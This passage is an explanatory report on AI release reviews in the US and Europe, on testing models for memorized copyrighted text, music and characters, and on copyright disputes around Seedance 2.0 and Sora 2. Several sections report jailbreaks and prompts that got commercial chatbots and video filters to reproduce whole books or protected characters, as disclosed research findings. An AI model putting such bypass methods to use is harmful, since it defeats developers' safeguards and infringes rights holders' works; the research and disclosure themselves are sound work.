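Neither the European nor the American system makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. A European review might also come too late to prevent harm, because the AI Office may not see the developer's risk report until launch day. Under the American framework, testers get the model itself, and they get it earlier.

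The European rules are better at settling a dispute because a developer can read the conditions for a recall in advance and challenge the Commission in court. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. To remove the model over Amazon's report, the Commission would have needed to connect the jailbreak to a serious risk at European level, which would probably have been difficult if older models on the market could do the same things.

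### Whether the review is worth the wait

A government can know things about a model's dangers that its developer cannot. For example, intelligence agencies may know which software flaws hostile states are already using, or which military systems could not survive a new kind of attack. Secret tests also avoid the problem OpenAI had with Astra, which remembered published flaws.

The two June cases provide little evidence that this advantage mattered. The known basis for the Fable order was a report from Amazon, and Anthropic could reproduce the supposedly dangerous result with models already on sale. Officials may also have had classified reasons. If so, they could have shared them with Anthropic's cleared staff or asked a judge to examine the evidence in private.

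A review could also make it easier for developers to be cautious, since none would lose ground to the others by waiting if all had to wait the same 30 days. Anthropic asked for rules of this kind in its account of Fable's return, set in regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

The 2026 process treated developers unequally. Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. Fable's competitors stayed on sale even though they could also reproduce the exploit. The August framework also leaves out open models, although AISI later found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Delaying closed models by a month does little to keep an ability from attackers if they can download an open model that has it.

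Smaller companies object instead to rules they have not seen, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. A large company that knows the criteria can prepare months ahead, while a smaller one may not find out that its model is covered until it is ready to launch.

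The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what worries the government. But the White House could publish the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it may take and how to appeal, without revealing any test questions.

Approving customers one at a time also meant that, for 13 days, about 20 organisations had a model their competitors could not buy, and the public did not know which organisations had it. Anthropic also selected who got access under Project Glasswing, but it published the names of its launch partners. When officials choose, a company may wonder whether access depends on its relations with the administration.

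Anthropic had particular reason to wonder whether the government was targeting it. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the company was being targeted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the decision was about safety or was an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence that Anthropic was not singled out, since OpenAI had to wait too. But OpenAI kept serving its existing customers and was able to negotiate, while Anthropic got no negotiation until its models were offline.

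Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Their criticism would apply even if every official had acted in good faith, because a company has to negotiate when the government publishes no reasons it can answer and offers no way to appeal.

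The arguments for review are strong enough to justify a short wait for models near the frontier, if the government publishes the procedure, keeps to a deadline and lets a court settle disputes. Until it does, a developer can limit the damage from an unexpected order. Before launch, it can take the tests that gave the most worrying results and run them on competitors' models, so that it has the comparison ready on the first day. It can also set up in advance a way to verify approved customers, so that an order covering some users does not force it to shut out everyone.

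## Testing whether a model reproduces copyrighted works

The American reviews of 2026 covered threats to national security, so developers still have to test for themselves whether their models reproduce copyrighted novels or songs. This testing matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a court might rule that the weights themselves are an illegal copy.

A model memorizes training material when it stores the material in its weights in a form it can reproduce. Extraction means getting the model to output that material exactly or almost exactly. A model can memorize a passage that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt does not prove that the model has not memorized the passage.

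### Why models memorize

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. A passage that appears once among trillions of words mostly contributes to general patterns of language. If it appears hundreds of times, the adjustments accumulate, and the model may give every word of the passage a very high probability.

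Learning to reproduce common phrases is useful for idioms and for texts anyone may copy, such as the Gettysburg Address. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit by novelists including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, explains that the same process also captures protected text. This early stage of training does not distinguish ordinary idioms from phrases that are common because people keep quoting a popular book.

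According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), repetition has the strongest influence on the rate of memorization. Larger models also tend to memorize more, and longer prompts make memorized passages easier to extract. Rijo cites a 2022 finding that GPT-J, with only six billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

Models of similar size can memorize very different amounts of the same book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compared three models of about 70 billion parameters on Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist*. They could extract passages covering about 49% of the book from Meta's Llama 3.1, but only 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 4% from DeepSeek's first large model. Newer generations of Llama also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Developers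 therefore have some control over memorization through their choice of data and training methods, and they cannot assume a new model will behave like the old one.

### Choosing works and setting limits

The standard test for text uses a 100-token passage from a known work. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 (about 38 words) exactly.

The choice of works strongly affects the result. Bestsellers, famous lyrics and widely quoted articles are the most likely to reveal a problem, while a random selection better estimates the typical rate of reproduction. A tester also needs some works published after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have memorized those, so any matches show how often the test gives a false positive.

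*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why memorization tests should compare a model's results on its training text with its results on text it has never seen. The researchers tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training. When they asked for only 10 tokens, the model correctly continued about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore text that a good model could predict without having seen it. Asking a chatbot to repeat a passage the tester has just typed is an even worse test, since the chatbot can do that with any text.

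A test that counts only exact matches above a minimum length will miss a copy in which the model has changed a comma or dropped a line. To catch these copies, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for runs of matching words and joined those separated by small gaps. They counted a joined passage only if it contained at least 100 matching words, excluding the words in the gaps. These rules make false alarms very unlikely, but would miss a complete chorus or poem of fewer than 100 words. A developer testing lyrics needs a lower minimum and more comparisons with text the model has not seen.

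Copyright law sets no number of words that anyone may safely copy, so a developer may need to have a person review matches that fall below the limit it uses in testing.

The developer should also test the product with web access off and then on. A chatbot that fetches a news article and quotes it at length has copied from the web page, and changing the training data would not fix that.

### How many samples a test needs

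A chatbot normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a copied passage once and something different the next time. A test therefore has to measure how often the passage appears.

The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

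Call that probability *q*. A single sample misses the passage with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To see the passage at least once with probability *p*, a tester needs

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

samples. With *q* at about 0.005, an even chance takes about 135 samples. A tester who stopped at 100 would miss the passage about 60% of the time.

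| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Samples for a 50% chance of seeing it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 48,600 | about 210,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 135 | 580 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 | 38 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 1 | 4 |

A fairly small change in the model's confidence in each token can determine whether a passage appears on the first try or almost never. Longer passages are also less likely to appear. If the model gives each correct token a 90% probability, it takes about 26,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing a 100-token passage.

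A developer can usually avoid this sampling for exact matches by multiplying the token probabilities, which it can read directly from its own model. Cooper and colleagues did this in their 2025 study and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. The probability of a near match is harder to calculate because many slightly different versions would count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that measuring a probability of 0.1% to within about 10% by sampling takes roughly 100,000 samples.

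A model can show evidence of having memorized a passage even when the passage is too improbable to appear in any feasible number of samples. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that some book passages were so much more probable than comparable unseen text that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was evidence of memorization. They therefore proposed calling a passage extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorized it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

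### What researchers extracted from books

The 2025 study tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. The researchers chose half of the books at random and picked the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated how much of the book they could extract.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It gives the share of each book covered by passages that the model would reproduce at least 1% or 50% of the time.

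| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the researchers drew on. A developer that reports a low average like this may still be about to release a model that has memorized an entire novel.

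Tests with short prompts can miss memorized text. Researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

These tests recovered a book in pieces, and each piece needed a prompt taken from the book. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 70B to try to generate the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. The result was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers called this an extreme case that did not represent most of the books they tested.

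Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that these open models lacked. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Their results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Did the model comply without a jailbreak? |
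|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | No |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*. As a control, the team tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and could not.

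The researchers warned against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and reported their best single run. Newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results show that refusals and filters on a product used by millions of people could fail to protect an entire book. The team told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

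A. Feder Cooper co-wrote all three of these extraction studies, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. Much of the opposing evidence comes from companies defending themselves in court.

### From a tiny rate to many copies

Few people ask a chatbot for a whole novel. A developer can estimate how often copying happens in ordinary use by searching its records of real conversations.

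OpenAI offered such an estimate on 4 September 2026, when it and Microsoft asked a New York court to rule for them without a trial in the case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers filed their own arguments that day, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) called this a critical new phase. OpenAI's brief has the same title as its brief against the novelists, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The brief in the publishers' case reports that an expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for their articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%.

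The rate is 1.2 cases per million conversations. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, the same rate would produce about 1,200 copied passages a day, or 438,000 a year. Most would be short. The longest passages that two of the publishers' experts identified were 29 and 43 words long.

The count includes only the works in the lawsuit. A rate for all copyrighted works would be higher, perhaps by a lot, since the search excluded other newspapers, books and songs. The denominator also includes conversations about recipes, homework or computer code, where nobody would expect a news article to appear. The rate of copying in conversations about the news must therefore be higher than 0.00012%.

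The same evidence can produce different copying rates, depending on whether the rate is calculated per conversation or per answer. In the novelists' case, OpenAI's expert found 14 copied passages in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00007%. Those conversations contained 95 million answers, so the rate per answer was 0.000015%. A developer that publishes a copying rate should say which works it searched for and whether it counted conversations, answers or users.

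In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions of others so that nobody could search them. They also said the company had replaced about 10% of the conversations the publishers had chosen, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

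These complaints matter more than ordinary sampling error. Finding 24 cases in 20 million conversations gives a 95% range of roughly 15 to 36 cases, and the rate would be very low anywhere in that range. Missing conversations could change that if they contained more copying than the rest. But the publishers' own experts also found very low rates, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, with each rate covering a different publisher's works.

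OpenAI's safeguards may explain some of the low rate. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million records from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing copying before and after the filter would help show how much the filter lowered the rate and how much memorized text it blocked.

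Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. By the 3/*n* rule for tests that find no cases, the true rate for such questions could still be about 0.004%. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts designed to force copying, some of them to models the public could not use. According to OpenAI, these prompts produced partial copies of less than 2.6% of the articles tested, and on average less than 4.4% of each copied article was reproduced.

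OpenAI presents these results as proof that copying is rare. They support that claim for ordinary use of the models in the lawsuit, the newest of which is GPT-4o mini, but they are weaker evidence about memorization. In the novelists' case, a similar effort with 5.3 million prompts produced a continuous passage of 1,899 words from George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that the passage is only 0.62% of the book, though it is several pages long.

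### Music, images and characters

A song can copy another song's melody in a different key, with different instruments and a new singer. Testers can't check for this kind of copying the way they compare text word for word, so they need a measure of similarity and often a person to judge the closest matches.

Google's MusicLM is an early example of a developer reporting such a test and withholding the model. Google trained the system, which turned written descriptions into music, on 280,000 hours of recordings. In *MusicLM*, Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) report choosing clips at random from this training data. For each clip, they gave the model a summary of how the music sounded and up to ten seconds of the clip, both in the numerical codes the model uses for sound. They then compared the next five seconds the model generated with the original.

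Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations were exact matches. Sequences with different codes could still sound alike, so the team also compared how often each code appeared and how similar the codes were. It set the threshold for an approximate match at a level of similarity that fewer than 0.01% of pairs of unrelated clips reached. About 1% of the examples met that threshold.

The training set contained five million clips, so 1% would be about 50,000. That number somewhat overstates the problem, because the closest matches tended to be repetitive sounds and a later stage of the system added variation to the final audio. The test also counted codes without regard to their order, so it could wrongly flag two pieces with similar sounds as copies and would not reliably detect the same melody in another style.

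In January 2023, Google researchers introduced MusicLM, a model that generates music from text, and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point", citing the risk of misappropriating creative work. Google opened a version to the public that May through AI Test Kitchen, its app for experimental products, and blocked some requests that named particular artists or asked for vocals. These limits addressed imitation but did not remove anything the model had memorized.

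*Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) tested for copying with software that places similar recordings close together. The researchers found 5,566 repeated recordings in the training data, then listened to the 50 generated pieces closest to any training recording and heard no copying. This method is practical for a developer with limited time, but it depends on the software ranking real copies among the closest matches.

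*ChatMusician* (2024), which describes a model that writes music in text notation, reports that 0.02% of examples were exact copies and that at least 80% of tokens matched in 0.24%. The researchers say they tested 500 samples, but a single match among 500 would be 0.2%. Without a clearer denominator, a developer can't learn much from these figures.

According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, a British court found limited trademark infringement because Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes put the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images on new pictures. A search for identical photographs would have missed these pictures.

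Characters are even harder to test for, because a model can draw a famous character in a new pose and setting. The picture matches no training image but may still infringe the owner's rights. The video generators Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2 brought this problem to wide attention. A developer can test for it by requesting characters by name, then by description, and finally with general prompts such as "a cartoon mouse". If a general prompt produces a recognizable character, blocking names will not be enough.

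### Remedies and how they fail

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Training data | Quotations of popular works remain | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse | Answers to requests for protected text | Users find a prompt that gets past the refusal | Only until someone retrains the model |
| Output filter | What users receive | It misses works outside its list and altered copies | No |
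| Licence | Legal permission | It covers only certain owners and uses | Yes, if it allows distribution of the weights |

Removing duplicates is the only one of these that reduces memorization itself. OpenAI has done it since at least GPT-2 in 2019. For GPT-3 it also looked for near duplicates, and for later models it searched for phrases repeated across documents, such as a passage that many book reviews quote. It also avoids repeating an excerpt in training until it has used the rest of the dataset. Developers have to take these steps before or during training. If a developer discovers a week before launch that its model has memorized a novel, it may have to choose between a long delay for retraining and a quicker remedy that leaves the novel in the weights.

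Refusals are quicker to add. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and decline requests for copyrighted text, and calls the results of its internal tests "enormously successful". GPT-4.1 refused to continue after one chapter of Harry Potter, which is some outside evidence that such training helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-complete copy shows how much a model can reproduce once someone gets past its refusals. Refusals also do little when a model happens to answer an innocent request with a memorized passage.

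An output filter can catch accidental copies. OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether an item is on a very long list. It sometimes flags text that is not on the list, but it never misses an exact entry. Even with this filter, OpenAI considers it impractical to check every answer against trillions of words of training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to repeat and put only those on the list.

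The filter may therefore miss works that were not in the tests used to build it, such as a particular songwriter's lyrics. A filter that looks for exact sequences can also miss a translation or a passage with a few changed words. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long passages from the commercial models despite their output filters. A more sensitive filter would catch more copies but would also block more lawful quotations and texts that are out of copyright.

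A developer with a licence can use a work without having to prevent every copy. But the licence has to cover the intended use, since permission to train on a novel may not include permission to display it. A song often has several owners, such as a publisher with rights in the lyrics and a record company with rights in the recording. No developer could realistically find and sign an agreement with everyone whose writing is on the web.

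Using several remedies together makes sense for a hosted model. OpenAI credits its low copying rates to this combination, although the published rates don't show how much each remedy contributes. A developer releasing open weights should assess the model without counting on protections that users can remove, as OpenAI did when it assessed the hacking ability of gpt-oss.

### Whether the weights are a copy

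A good filter may be enough to make a release lawful if copyright law applies only to what a model outputs. But if the weights themselves are an infringing copy, a filter does not remove it, and anyone who publishes the weights may be distributing that copy.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it. They think this is the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy, and they suggest changing the law. American courts had not yet decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, disclosed that he had represented defendants in some of the cases the article discusses.

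Under this approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, which the researchers could generate from a few words, but not of *Sandman Slim*. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ would count as memorized in the scientific sense but not as copied in the legal one. The approach doesn't settle how much effort still counts as straightforward, or whether a refusal or filter should affect whether a model is considered to contain a copy.

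A German court reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found two acts of copying: storing the lyrics in the model and showing them to users. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, covered the memorized lyrics.

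The ease of extraction seems to have mattered. The court found that no deceptive prompting was necessary, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that memorized tokens often had probabilities close to 100%. At 99% per token, a 50-token passage would appear in about three in five attempts. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

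A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge held that Stable Diffusion's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns learned in training.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its rights. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes. The London court therefore did not have to weigh evidence like GEMA's, which showed the model reproducing particular works almost unchanged. A model could also memorize popular lyrics while memorizing few of the millions of photographs in its training data.

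Neither ruling is final. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and that a judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending before a higher court.

Getty's appeal could affect open and hosted models very differently. If Getty wins, Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion to be at risk in Britain, because users import the weights when they download them. The web version would presumably not be at risk, because it runs on servers abroad. A developer could then lawfully serve British customers from abroad using weights that it could not lawfully publish in Britain.

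The potential cost is much higher for open weights too. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues assumed in 2025 that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B at least a million times. That could mean a million unlawful distributions of every book the model had memorized, unless they fell under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

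The researchers saw no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than hosted ones, but they also opposed protecting every developer regardless of its training choices. Until the courts settle the matter, a developer planning to publish weights has a stronger reason to delay release so it can remove more duplicates and retrain than one selling access to the same model. Before publishing the weights, it should at least test whether the model reproduces the most popular works, checking each one individually.

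## Handling copyright complaints around a launch

Testing for copying can reveal many problems in advance, but rights holders often object only when they see what the public makes with a product. By then the developer may have customers in one country and a launch planned in others. It has five main ways to respond:

- It can launch and defend itself in court, usually by arguing that the law lets it train on protected works.
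- It can launch with blocks on famous characters, real faces or particular titles.
- It can license the works first and launch once the owners have signed.
- It can hold the product back from countries where it expects the most trouble.
- It can withdraw the product.

Developers often combine these. ByteDance and OpenAI tried most of them with two video generators, Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2.

### Seedance 2.0 in China

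ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 through its Dreamina platform and its AI assistant Doubao, Screen Daily reported. The model turns text, pictures, sound or existing footage into short, realistic videos. ByteDance initially offered it only in China.

A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt made ByteDance's AI video model famous. Ruairi Robinson posted it on 11 February, the day before the official launch, and wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reported that other users made a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool and a short version of *The Lord of the Rings*.

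Within days, Disney, Netflix, Paramount Skydance, Sony Pictures and Warner Bros. Discovery sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, which demand that the recipient stop and often threaten a lawsuit. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent one on 20 February. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the letter was the MPA's first to a major AI company. The MPA gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done about the problem.

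The studios complained about both the videos and the training. The MPA's letter included examples of videos that copied its members' characters. Disney accused ByteDance of training the model on its characters without permission, and Warner Bros. called the use of its material "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. A filter can stop a model from showing users Darth Vader, but it doesn't address a claim that the company had no right to train on *Star Wars*.

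ByteDance responded by restricting a product that people were already using. SpaceDaily reported that the company acknowledged the concerns in a statement to AFP on 15 February. According to an AI-generated timeline accompanying Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026), ByteDance executive Li Liang announced a temporary stop to realistic human faces and protected characters the same day.

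The new filters made the model less useful to Chinese customers. According to The Decoder, paying users said it was rejecting harmless prompts much more often. ByteDance also reportedly let business customers make videos only for distribution within China, and required them to commit at least 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million) before it would negotiate.

### The suspended launch and the rollout through CapCut

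ByteDance had reportedly planned to offer Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. Businesses would get it through BytePlus, the company's cloud service, and consumers outside China through a separate app. On 14 March the news site The Information reported that ByteDance had suspended the plan while its lawyers dealt with the legal problems and its engineers added safeguards.

Eleven days later, the model was available in several countries through CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. The public evidence for these steps varies in quality:

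| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Launch in China | ByteDance |
| Mid-March | Planned launch in the rest of the world | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| By 14 March | Suspension of that launch | Two unnamed people, through The Information; other unnamed sources, through Caixin |
| By 25 March | Access for some paying CapCut users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico | CapCut |
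| 25 March | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East | CapCut |
| 28 March | First countries in Europe | CapCut |
| 31 March | Japan | CapCut |
| 7 April | United States | CapCut |

Reuters' *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report of a suspension and that ByteDance had not immediately responded to it. Caixin's separate confirmation two days later makes the report considerably more credible. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) described a "phased rollout" and did not mention a suspension.

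The suspension probably happened, because a paid feature in seven countries falls well short of the worldwide launch that was reportedly planned. Its length is harder to establish because, according to Engadget's *ByteDance has reportedly suspended the global rollout*, it was unclear exactly when ByteDance had meant to release the model more widely.

CapCut announced several safeguards with the rollout. Its safety and copyright teams had tested the model with an outside company that specializes in attacking AI systems. Users could not make videos from images or footage containing real faces, and filters were meant to block protected characters. CapCut also added an invisible watermark to help it recognize a Seedance video even after someone had edited it or posted it elsewhere, though the watermark does not prevent copying.

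The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that testers could still use inventive prompts to get past the filters and generate figures that strongly suggested a real person or a protected character. CapCut gave no failure rate for its filters.

Business customers also lost the use of real faces, but approved BytePlus customers could choose from more than 10,000 virtual people or get explicit permission from a real person, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. An advertiser could therefore still put a realistic person in a video, but could not simply upload a photograph of a film star.

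The restrictions did not obviously make the model worse at handling the requests it still accepted. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 was in the top two on two public rankings of video models after the relaunch. Such rankings mostly measure how good the videos look, so they would not capture users' frustration at refused requests.

### Which countries had to wait

CapCut's first list left out the United States and India. BytePlus also left out the United States when it opened the model to businesses in more than 100 countries. CapCut's later updates name the United States and Japan but not India.

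ByteDance did not explain the rollout order, but it roughly corresponds to the complaints. The last two countries in CapCut's updates were the United States, where the studios' letters came from, and Japan, which had opened an inquiry into videos of anime characters. By the time the model reached them, ByteDance had tried its filters on customers elsewhere for at least several days.

In a letter of 17 March, published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch told ByteDance to shut the model down and remove unlicensed works from its data. They called the company's promises of better safeguards "a delay tactic". ByteDance launched the model in the United States three weeks later. It has not disclosed what it trained the model on, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed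 anything.

A regional hold limits who can make videos, but people anywhere can watch them. ByteDance offered Seedance 2.0 only in China when the Cruise and Pitt clip spread, and Hollywood still objected. Withholding a product from the United States may reduce a developer's exposure to American damages and keep American users from making more such videos, but the owners of famous characters will still find out about videos made elsewhere.

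### From the letters to an agreement

ByteDance released a newer version, Seedance 2.5, in July 2026. On 17 August it signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA covering its video and image models. According to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), ByteDance said the newer models had stronger protections, and both sides agreed to keep working on them.

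The agreement came just under six months after the MPA's letter. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reported that the two sides had not readily shared specific details. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) largely reproduces the announcement, which concerns "guardrails" and mentions no licence or payment. The announcement also gives no public answer to the complaint about training data.

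Disney did make a licensing deal with TikTok that month, but for existing footage. 毕 (2026) reported in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”* that, under an agreement announced on 5 August, TikTok's users may use material from hundreds of productions by Disney brands such as Pixar and Marvel. Letting fans reuse clips Disney made itself is a smaller concession than letting a model invent new scenes with its characters.

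### Sora 2 and the change to asking permission

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI originally planned to let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. Users soon made videos of characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and studios and talent agencies warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew.

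The choice between an opt-out and an opt-in rule matters most for copyright owners who do nothing. Under an opt-out rule, a cartoonist who has never heard of Sora has in effect given OpenAI permission to use their characters, whereas an opt-in rule requires OpenAI to ask first. Large studios can protect themselves under either rule, though opting out takes some work.

OpenAI changed course soon after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", under which Sora already required people's consent before others could put them in videos. He also promised to share some revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, and warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

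Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch. The company chose to launch under the looser rule and tightened it after people objected.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a three-year licence to use more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* characters. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer. Most of the announced money was therefore going to OpenAI, although a developer normally expects to pay for a licence. The two companies still had to negotiate the final contracts.

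OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Disney deal had not been finalized and that no money had changed hands. The Next Web listed the deal's collapse among the events that came before the shutdown, while The Express Tribune described it as a result of the shutdown. The Express Tribune's account fits better with Disney's statement, in which the company thanked OpenAI for a constructive collaboration and did not suggest an earlier break.

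CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that OpenAI attributed the closure to growing demand for computing power and a decision to focus on other work, not to copyright. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. Altman's post from the previous autumn supports this explanation. He wrote that users were making far more videos than OpenAI expected and that the company would have to find a way to make money from them. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. The new limits on characters may have made the app less popular, but no published evidence separates their effect from the end of a fad.

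The Sora app closed on 26 April 2026, just under seven months after Sora 2's launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for businesses that used the model through their own software.

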